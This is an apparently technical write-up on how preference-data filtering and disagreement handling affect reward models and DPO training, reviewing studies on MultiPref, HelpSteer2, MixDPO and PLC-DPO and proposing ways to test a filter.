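A standard reward model gives each response one score, so its scores can indicate uncertainty about a pair only by being about equal. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't score divisive pairs this way. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, using labels that combined the raters' scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, 1.22 on divisive pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

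Training a Bradley–Terry model on every rater's vote in MultiPref, instead of the majority label, made it less confident in general and slightly worse at identifying divisive pairs. The average probability it gave the favoured response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed which response was better, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were tied.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of opinions about each response. For response A, it outputs a mean reward $\mu_A$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$, which is large if people should disagree about the response. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution:

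$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

A rater who likes one of two similar responses tends to like the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. During training, $\rho$ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed cut-offs turn this distribution into predicted votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of votes are close to the real ones. Two pairs with equal means can then have very different predictions:

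| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Strong preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 23% |

The first row describes a near tie, and the second describes a pair that divides people. Zhang and colleagues identify divisive pairs by low values of $|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier that predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags responses that seem likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

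| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset improves AUROC for detecting divisive pairs by about 0.16. On MultiPref, it does so without losing accuracy in predicting which response raters prefer. But detection is still poor. Suppose 15% of pairs are divisive and the detector's scores for divisive and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.648, only about 27% of the pairs in the 15% that the detector rates most likely to be divisive would actually be divisive. A developer who dropped that 15% would mostly remove pairs on which people agree.

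An earlier version of the mean-and-variance model, trained only on which response won, did worse on both measures. One likely reason is that winners alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves each response's probability of winning unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs do determine the scale, because doubling the means and standard deviations would lower the predicted number of ties.

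Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two labels to individual responses, one for whether the response passes a low bar and one for whether it passes a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people think a response passes the low bar while 16% think it passes the high one, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With shares of 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. They report consistent improvements on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they get the labels by applying the bars to scores from a reward model or judge, which may not reflect how much people differ.

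Ordinary reward models and judges are a poor substitute for more votes on these pairs. *Diverging Preferences* shows this for margins, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) shows it for agreement with average human ratings. One 70-billion-parameter reward model had a correlation of 0.246 with human ratings on 500 pairs, but 0.108 on the 325 that raters disputed most. Part of that drop is unavoidable because average ratings on disputed pairs tend to cluster near the middle, which leaves less variation to predict.

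### What a unanimity filter does to a 70:30 split

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pairs with a detailed response and a brief one, and on each pair 70% of people prefer the detailed response. Four randomly chosen raters judge every pair, and a filter keeps only unanimous verdicts. The share that survives is

$$0.7^4+0.3^4=0.2401+0.0081=0.2482$$

The filter therefore keeps about 2,482 pairs. The detailed response wins 2,401 of them and the brief response wins 81, so filtering has changed a 70:30 split to 97:3.

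| People who prefer the detailed response | Pairs that survive | Surviving pairs it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 15.5% | 84% |
| 70% | 24.8% | 97% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 99.98% |

Majority voting also exaggerates the split, but less. If the filter dropped only the 2–2 verdicts, the detailed response would win 89% of the remaining pairs. Recording all four votes would preserve the 70:30 split.

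In general, requiring $n$ raters to agree raises the odds of each winner to the power $n$. In the Bradley–Terry model, this multiplies the reward difference by $n$, so with four raters it grows here from 0.85 to 3.39. If the model described people exactly and every pair had four raters, the filter would multiply every reward by four and leave the ranking of responses unchanged. A developer could cancel the effect by making the drift penalty $\beta$ four times larger.

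The filter also matters less than the 97:3 figure suggests when a developer optimizes hard for reward. If the reference model gives the two kinds of response equal probability and $\beta=1$, the best language model under the penalised objective gives the detailed response 70% of the time without the filter and 97% with it. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives the detailed response more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. Training a single model to maximise one reward can therefore nearly eliminate the response the minority prefers, even without filtering.

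Rescaling can't repair two problems the filter causes. The filter removes the evidence that 30% of people wanted something else, which a developer would need to offer a choice of styles. It also changes the mix of topics in the dataset, because pairs with a 90:10 split are five times as likely to be kept as evenly split ones. If people mostly agree about facts and disagree about refusals, few comparisons of refusals will remain.

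The distortion arises only when people disagree about the same pair. A 70:30 split across the whole dataset does not by itself cause it. If everyone prefers the detailed response on 70% of the pairs and the brief one on the rest, every verdict is unanimous and the filter removes nothing.

### HelpSteer2's exclusion rule

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used an agreement filter in *HelpSteer2*. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. They excluded a pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points for either response, which removed about 10% of the samples. Together with other quality checks, this process discarded about half of all annotations.

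The team describes the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. They acknowledge that some differences come from subjectivity or individual preference rather than misunderstanding, but the rule treats both kinds of difference the same way.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues filtered three to five direct comparisons per pair with the rule that NVIDIA later used for HelpSteer3. The limit on spread removed 10% of the pairs. They also excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero, on the grounds that such labels may add noise. This removed 22% of the rest and left 7,118 pairs. The scale has no zero, so raters had to pick a side, and many of these near-zero pairs may be true ties. MultiPref's raters could call a pair a tie, and *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that they did so in 26% of votes, excluding pairs with very long texts.

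One of NVIDIA's examples shows that the number of raters can determine whether a disputed pair is kept. Votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 lead to exclusion because the three closest, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. With a fifth vote of 2, the three closest become 2, 2 and 3, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear preference for the second response. Two of the five raters preferred the first response, one of them strongly, but the final label reflects neither vote. The rule therefore excludes some disputed pairs but keeps others with labels that hide the disagreement.

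NVIDIA measures agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It uses a version that penalises larger disagreements more. For the direct comparisons, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after NVIDIA selected votes and applied the spread limit, and to 0.878 after it excluded near-zero pairs. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report values above 0.8 in every part of the dataset and credit them partly to the same kind of filtering.

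These increases are weak evidence of better labels, because removing the votes that disagree raises kappa even if the votes are random. Suppose five raters each flip a coin to answer 2 or −2. At least three always match, so the rule would keep three identical votes for every pair, and kappa would reach 1. HelpSteer2's raters were clearly not guessing, since kappa was already well above zero before the selection. A fairer test would compare the final labels with votes from new raters.

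### The case for removing disputed pairs

A developer whose language model serves everyone may want it to follow a consistent policy when people disagree about how it should respond. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of refusing whenever anyone thinks the model should and asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. Labels from divided raters would support such a policy on some pairs and contradict it on others. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying divisive pairs so that developers can remove them or treat them separately during training.

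But people will still ask the questions after the pairs are removed. A model trained without the disputed pairs about necklaces will extrapolate how much to write from the pairs on which raters agreed. If the longer response usually wins those, the model will probably write at length about necklaces too. A developer with a policy would do better to relabel the disputed pairs to match it than to delete them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that aggregation determines which valid interpretations remain available to a learning system.

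Another reason to remove disputed pairs is that some disputes come from mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, errors contributed to 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. At those rates, dropping every disputed pair would remove about six error-free pairs for each pair with an error in MultiPref, and about three in HelpSteer2.

These are also errors in the responses, which some raters missed or considered minor, so many of the pairs should have a correct label. If one careful rater found a false statement that three others overlooked, the pair is hard and potentially valuable. Checking the facts would keep it, an agreement filter would drop it, and a majority vote would probably reverse its label.

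Careless voting is a better reason to filter, but the filter should remove votes instead of pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding annotations from people who answer inconsistently, along with items on which the wording of the question changes the answer. This can keep a pair when two reliable raters disagree on it, and can also remove unanimous votes by people who answered without reading.

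Removing disputed pairs can help DPO for a reason that has little to do with human disagreement. In a fifth of the sampled MultiPref disputes, the two responses refuse in different ways, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less often. Dropping those pairs could therefore help even if the majority label is right.

### Training with and without disputed pairs

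Two recent experiments compare agreed and disputed data directly. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,536 social media posts, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. It turned each post into a preference pair, with the majority's answer as the chosen response and the opposite answer as the rejected one. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o after DPO on different subsets of these pairs. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

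| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Even 3–3 splits only | 665 | 0.653 |
| Unanimous only | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Half with the highest reliability scores, mostly unanimous | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Training only on pairs on which people split evenly made the model worse than no training at all, which is unsurprising because these pairs have no majority and their labels are arbitrary. However, including the disputed pairs in the full dataset did no measurable harm. Leaving them out saved computation, but a random half of the data worked about as well as the most reliable half.

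With only 554 training pairs, dropping disputed pairs sometimes hurt. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.512 when trained on unanimous pairs and 0.543 when trained on random ones. For a Qwen model of the same size, the scores were 0.528 and 0.533. Llama's disadvantage disappeared when the team chose reliable pairs but kept the dataset's mix of agreed and disputed posts, which suggests that the small model needed some borderline posts. However, adjusting the threshold for answering "yes" improved the untrained models more than any of these small training sets did, so the differences may reflect how readily a model answers "yes" more than what it learned about sexism.

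Ali and colleagues tested five ways of handling disagreement and found larger differences. They used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, then had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, score the toxicity of the models' outputs. The table gives the average change from the models before DPO.

| Treatment of ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
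| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as keeping only the responses that all raters scored the same. Much of this gap could come from the filter leaving less data. Raters gave different scores to 85.3% of the responses, so only about 15% remained. The filter counted even a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale as a disagreement.

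Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both start from the same responses. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, which suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information. But an average can also preserve finer differences in degree, so the gain may not come from representing opposing views.

Keeping disagreement in the training labels can also have drawbacks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using the proportion of raters who chose each label. The classifiers' predictions matched the raters better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. The classifiers also marked more comments as contested than the raters did.

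All three experiments involve sexism or toxicity, where responses are shorter or the standard is narrower than in general chat. None tests whether a general assistant gets better or worse when a developer removes equal numbers of disputed and agreed pairs from its training data.

Overall scores could also miss the effect of filtering. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert raters with crowdworkers in MultiPref, where two of each rated every pair. The two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs. Under one tie-breaking rule, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels favor opposite responses on 29.8% of pairs, yet both groups rank the six models that wrote the responses in the same order. A filter could likewise change which people a model satisfies without changing its rank.

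Judging models add their own bias. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on disputed MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused. It chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also examined the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In five of the six cases where a model responded to an ambiguous prompt by asking for clarification, the benchmark's judge marked that response as the loser.

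## Alternatives to discarding, and how to test a filter

Deleting a pair treats every fault the same way. A developer who knows what is wrong with a pair can often do better by changing its label or how the model trains on it.

One formula covers most of the label changes. Let $m$ be the margin that the model in training gives the pair, and $q$ the share of careful raters who would prefer the response labelled chosen. Ordinary training assumes $q = 1$. The more general loss

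$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

is lowest at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so $q$ sets the margin that training aims for.

| Kind of pair | Value of $q$ | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pair, correct label | Close to 1 | Large |
| Reversed pair | Close to 0 | Large, in the other direction |
| True tie | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pair that divides people 70:30 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

A hard pair can keep its label, but the developer can postpone training on it until the model has learned easier pairs. For a divisive pair, $q$ preserves the split between annotators but not how strongly each side feels. Capturing that strength requires something like a distributional reward model.

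*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds a tie as a third possible verdict. In one version, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$, the rejected one wins with probability $\sigma(-m-\alpha)$, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of a tie is 46% at a margin of zero and 10% at a margin of 3, so labelling a pair as a tie pulls its margin back toward zero. Every DPO margin starts at zero, so the tie label has no effect at first and only counteracts later drift.

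### Reversing labels or removing pairs

Reversing labels is riskier than removing pairs, because every correct label that the filter flags by mistake becomes an error. Yeh and Li tried both treatments with five ways of flagging pairs on four datasets, training Llama 3 8B with DPO each time. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning gave the final models' responses higher average scores after removal in 16 of the 20 comparisons. These are its scores for the filter that flags a pair when most of six reward models vote against the label:

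| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing labels did nearly as well as removing pairs on HH, but on the other three datasets it did worse than leaving the labels alone. Yeh and Li point out that reversing a label can't fix a vague prompt or a pair of harmful responses.

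Some of these differences may come from unstable training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models voted against gave a score of 3.27, about half the score with no cleaning. The majority filter removes those pairs and more, yet it scored 8.48. Both results are hard to explain by any one property of the labels.

Reversal therefore makes sense mainly where someone has checked that the flagged labels are usually wrong, as the Skywork team did.

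### MixDPO

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes keeping the closest pairs but no longer training on them as comparisons. The method, MixDPO, has three steps:

1. Sort the pairs by rating gap, widest first.
2. Train with DPO, in that order, on every pair with a gap of at least 0.5.
3. On the remaining pairs, ignore the rejected response and train the model to imitate the chosen one.

In UltraFeedback, the third step covers 7,387 pairs. It uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which avoids likelihood displacement.

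The design follows from an experiment by Pang and colleagues. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. The group with the widest gaps gave the best raw and length-controlled win rates, and results got worse as the gaps narrowed. The groups probably also differ in the quality of their chosen responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

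A smaller test used 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, either both high or both low. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 2.7% with the high-rated responses and to 2.9% with the low-rated ones. Mistral's win rate rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with the high-rated responses and to 3.3% with the low-rated ones. The labels on such pairs are arbitrary, so small changes in either direction are unsurprising.

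The main results cover AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge scores from 0 to 10.

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
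| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across the three benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard, Llama scored almost 4 points lower with MixDPO than with DPO. The comparison also somewhat favours MixDPO, because the team trained the MixDPO models itself and tried several learning rates, but took the DPO models ready-made from another project. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, which starts out much stronger, the length-controlled win rate was 29.5% for MixDPO and 19.5% for DPO. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 3.5% and 2.4%.

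To see what each part adds, the team took one model that had finished DPO on the sorted wider-gap pairs and either continued DPO on the last 7,387 pairs, trained on them by imitation, or stopped. Sorting helped by itself. Compared with stopping early, imitation clearly raised the length-controlled win rate and lowered the raw one only slightly. This suggests the last stage mainly made the answers shorter, and Pang and colleagues credit it with counteracting DPO's tendency toward long responses.

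Using imitation on more pairs hurt performance. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the win rate to 3.8%, the rate the model had started with.

The method also did worse when the team sorted pairs by a reward model's margin (7.1%) or by the distance between the two responses' embeddings (8.8%). But those runs used a tenth of the learning rate, so they don't show that rating gaps are the better measure.

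### Preference information or good text

MixDPO's gain is weak evidence on whether close comparisons are useful. GPT-4 gave both responses the same rating in each of the 7,387 pairs, so it expressed no preference for the model to learn. The last stage also doesn't use the rejected response.

Perhaps the chosen responses are just good text to imitate. Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap between it and the rejected one, give some reason to think so. They studied a form of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained writes the rejected ones. They prove that, for small $\beta$, its gradient is close to that of imitating the chosen responses with a penalty for drift. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, and plain imitation raised it to 35.8%.

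But when Pang and colleagues trained Llama to imitate every chosen response in UltraFeedback, its length-controlled win rate fell to 0.3%. Response quality probably explains much of the difference. Pan's team used a reward model to pick the best of five responses per prompt, whereas a chosen response in UltraFeedback may be only the better of two mediocre ones. Brief imitation training after DPO may also have an effect that imitation alone can't, such as undoing some of DPO's excesses.

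One useful control would be training a model to imitate the *rejected* responses from the same pairs, which should work about as well if the labels carry no information. A second would be training it to imitate the chosen responses from 7,387 wide-gap pairs. If that works better, the close pairs have no special value.

The threshold test is arguably better evidence for the paper's title than the main result is. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 moves 11,266 pairs with a gap of exactly half a point from DPO to imitation, and the win rate drops by 8 points. Those pairs may contain real preferences that DPO had been using, or two and a half times as much imitation may have undone the earlier training. Dropping the half-point pairs would show which explanation is right.

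### The study cited on truthfulness

Pang and colleagues also say that filtering out difficult pairs can hurt DPO on "truthworthy" tasks, which could mean truthful or trustworthy. They cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), in which Xu, Fu and colleagues compare DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. That paper doesn't support the claim on either reading.

The relevant experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which response people preferred and whether each response is safe. The filter used the safety labels rather than margins. It first removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, which made the trained model safer and more helpful. It then removed pairs in which both were safe, which made the model safer still but less helpful. Xu and colleagues say helpfulness fell because the second step, meant to remove noise and controversy, also removed some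 high-quality data.

They measured helpfulness and safety, not truthfulness, and safety improved with both steps. The result is still relevant to filtering because two safe responses can differ greatly in usefulness, so a filter that requires a contrast in safety removes comparisons a model could learn helpfulness from.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* provides some direct evidence on truthfulness from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Mistral scored 53.1 after DPO on all of UltraFeedback and 46.0 after Selective DPO, which keeps only the easiest half. Llama scored 53.5 and 53.9, respectively. Filtering may therefore hurt truthfulness in some models, but a drop in one of two comparisons is weak evidence.

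### PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps every pair and revises its treatment as training proceeds. From a pair's standardised implicit margin, $z$, it computes a weight for each of three treatments:

| Treatment | Weight proportional to | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the label | $e^{z/0.55}$ | Ordinary DPO loss |
| Reverse the label | $e^{-z/0.55}$ | DPO loss with the responses swapped |
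| Treat as a tie | $e^{-\lvert z\rvert/1.15}$ | $\log(1+e^{\lvert m\rvert})$, lowest at a margin of zero |

The method multiplies each of these by a fixed starting weight, then scales the three results to add up to one. To guard against correcting too early, it uses DPO alone for the first 7% of training. After that, it blends the corrected loss with the DPO loss, giving the correction more influence when one treatment clearly dominates.

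Suppose the three starting weights are equal and a pair has $z = -1.5$. Reversal gets 98% of the weight, and once the correction is at full strength, the corrected loss makes up 83% of the total. At $z = 0$, each treatment gets a third of the weight. Because no treatment dominates, the decision is deferred and the model trains on the original label with ordinary DPO for the time being, even when that label is little better than a guess.

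With equal starting weights, the tie treatment can never have the largest weight, because $e^{-|z|/1.15}$ is at most 1 and one of the other two terms is always at least 1. Its weight was also small in practice. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.08 for pairs with unanimous raters, 0.09 for pairs with some disagreement, and 0.10 for pairs that raters most often judged a tie. The order is sensible, but the method hardly treats any of these groups as ties.

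The ablation is consistent with this. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures are average win rates against ordinary DPO on four sets of prompts, so 50% means no improvement.

| Version | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tie treatment | 57.6% |
| No standardising of margins | 57.5% |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
| No reversal | 51.6% |
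| No warm-up or confidence safeguard | 48.9% |

Reversal and the safeguards account for most of the gain. Removing the tie treatment or the standardising reduces the gain by about 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. When Cho and colleagues trained the full method with three random seeds, its win rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on two benchmarks and 7 points on a third, which has only 80 prompts.

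PLC-DPO helps most when many labels are wrong. On two comparatively clean datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, its average win rate against DPO was 50% to 51%. After the team reversed 30% of the labels, it beat DPO trained on the same data 72% and 70% of the time. When the team replaced 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs of equal score, the win rate rose from 58% to 69%.

It is worse at finding wrong labels on hard pairs. In one test, the team reversed labels only on hard pairs, altering 5% of the dataset. The altered pairs got an average reversal weight of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the rest, so the method gave more weight to reversing labels the team hadn't changed. Some of those labels were surely wrong already, but a developer who expects a few errors among the hard pairs shouldn't rely on this method to find them.

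### Inspecting what a filter drops

Before choosing any of these treatments, a developer needs to know what the filter is removing. Yeh and Li call for a benchmark with partly verified labels to measure this, and a developer can build a small one for a single dataset.

In this invented example, a filter drops 20,000 of 60,000 pairs. The developer draws 400 of the dropped pairs at random and gives each to five careful raters, who see the responses in random order without the original label. The raters can call a tie, and they say how strongly they prefer the winner. For maths or factual questions, they also check the answers. The developer decides in advance how to sort the verdicts, for example by counting strong preferences on both sides as a divided pair. Suppose the results are these:

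| Kind of pair | Pairs in the sample | Share, with 95% interval | Estimated number dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 88 | 22% ± 4 | 3,600–5,200 |
| True tie | 120 | 30% ± 4 | 5,100–6,900 |
| Correct label, real difference | 132 | 33% ± 5 | 5,700–7,500 |
| Divides people | 60 | 15% ± 3 | 2,300–3,700 |

The intervals are $\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share and $n$ is the sample size. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs by hand. With a sample of that size, the interval around 30% would be 13 percentage points in each direction.

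A sample of the *kept* pairs is just as important. If 20 of 400 kept pairs are reversed, the kept data contains about 2,000 reversed labels, and the filter removes roughly 4,400 of the 6,400 reversed labels, or 69%. If 22% of the kept pairs were reversed, the same rate as in the dropped pairs, the filter would be no better than random at finding errors.

In the example, the filter removes more correct labels than reversed ones, but that is not enough reason to restore the pairs unchanged. Among the dropped pairs with a clear winner, 40% of the labels are wrong. By the earlier formula, a flip rate of 40% leaves at most 4% of the information that clean labels would provide. Correcting the labels could make these pairs valuable. If a verdict takes five minutes, the sample of 400 takes about 170 hours of rating, while relabelling all 20,000 would take more than 8,000, so it makes sense to find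 out whether corrected labels help before relabelling them all.

### Training with and without the dropped pairs

The second half of the test compares models trained on different versions of the data. It needs at least the filtered set, the full set and a random subset the same size as the filtered set. Without the random subset, the developer can't tell whether a gain comes from the filter's choices or from training on less data. Two more versions add 4,000 of the dropped pairs back to the filtered set, one with their original labels and the other with corrected labels.

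The developer should tune the learning rate and drift penalty with equal effort for each version, and train each version at least three times. The developer should also compare the quality, length and topic of the chosen responses in the filtered and random sets. If the filter has raised the average quality of the chosen responses, as rating-gap filters tend to, a second random set matched on quality would show how much of the gain comes from better responses.

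The test questions need to include subtle comparisons as a separate group. Careful raters should pick them, since using the filter's own margins would build its blind spots into the test. Suppose a reward model gives these accuracies on 2,000 clear and 2,000 subtle comparisons with verified labels:

| Training data | Clear comparisons | Subtle comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, 60,000 | 88.0% | 63.5% |
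| Random set, 40,000 | 87.0% | 62.5% |
| Filtered set, 40,000 | 90.0% | 59.0% |
| Filtered set plus 4,000, original labels | 89.5% | 59.5% |
| Filtered set plus 4,000, corrected labels | 90.0% | 63.0% |

The filter helped by about 2 points on clear comparisons and hurt by about 3 on subtle ones. With this many questions, differences that large are unlikely to be sampling error, although variation between training runs adds to that error. A single overall score would not have shown either effect, since the filtered and random sets average 74.5% and 74.8%. The last two rows suggest that the dropped pairs contained useful information, which the wrong labels had hidden.

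For a language model, the developer would compare written answers instead, and the choice of judge matters more. Cho and colleagues used a Skywork reward model as their main judge, which gave PLC-DPO a win rate against DPO of 61% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77% on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same model's answers, using a smaller sample for AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 57% and 61%. PLC-DPO still beat DPO on both, but its lead on Vicuna shrank by more than half.

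Two judges can also disagree about whether filtering helped. When Yeh and Li removed the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest reward margins, GPT-4o judged that the cleaned model won or tied 58% to 68% of the time, depending on how many pairs they removed, but the average score from the held-out reward model fell at every setting. Part of the conflict may come from counting ties as successes, since two identical models would then score above 50%. A second judge should come from a different developer than the model that scored the pairs, and human raters should check a sample of its verdicts.

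Repeating the comparison with a larger model tests whether the dropped pairs were merely too hard for the small one. Across all these comparisons, the outcomes point in different directions:

| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Filtered set beats both others, on clear and subtle comparisons | The filter removed noise |
| Filtered and random sets both beat the full set by the same amount | Training on less data helped, and the choice of pairs didn't matter |
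| Filtered set matches the full set and beats the random one | The dropped pairs were mostly redundant, so the filter saves computation |
| Filtered set loses to the random one on subtle comparisons | The filter removed useful information |
| Corrected labels help but original ones don't | The pairs were useful and the labels were noise |
| The gain disappears with a second judge | The filter matched the first judge's tastes |
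| The gain shrinks as the model grows | The smaller model couldn't use some of the dropped pairs, or the larger one copes better with noise |
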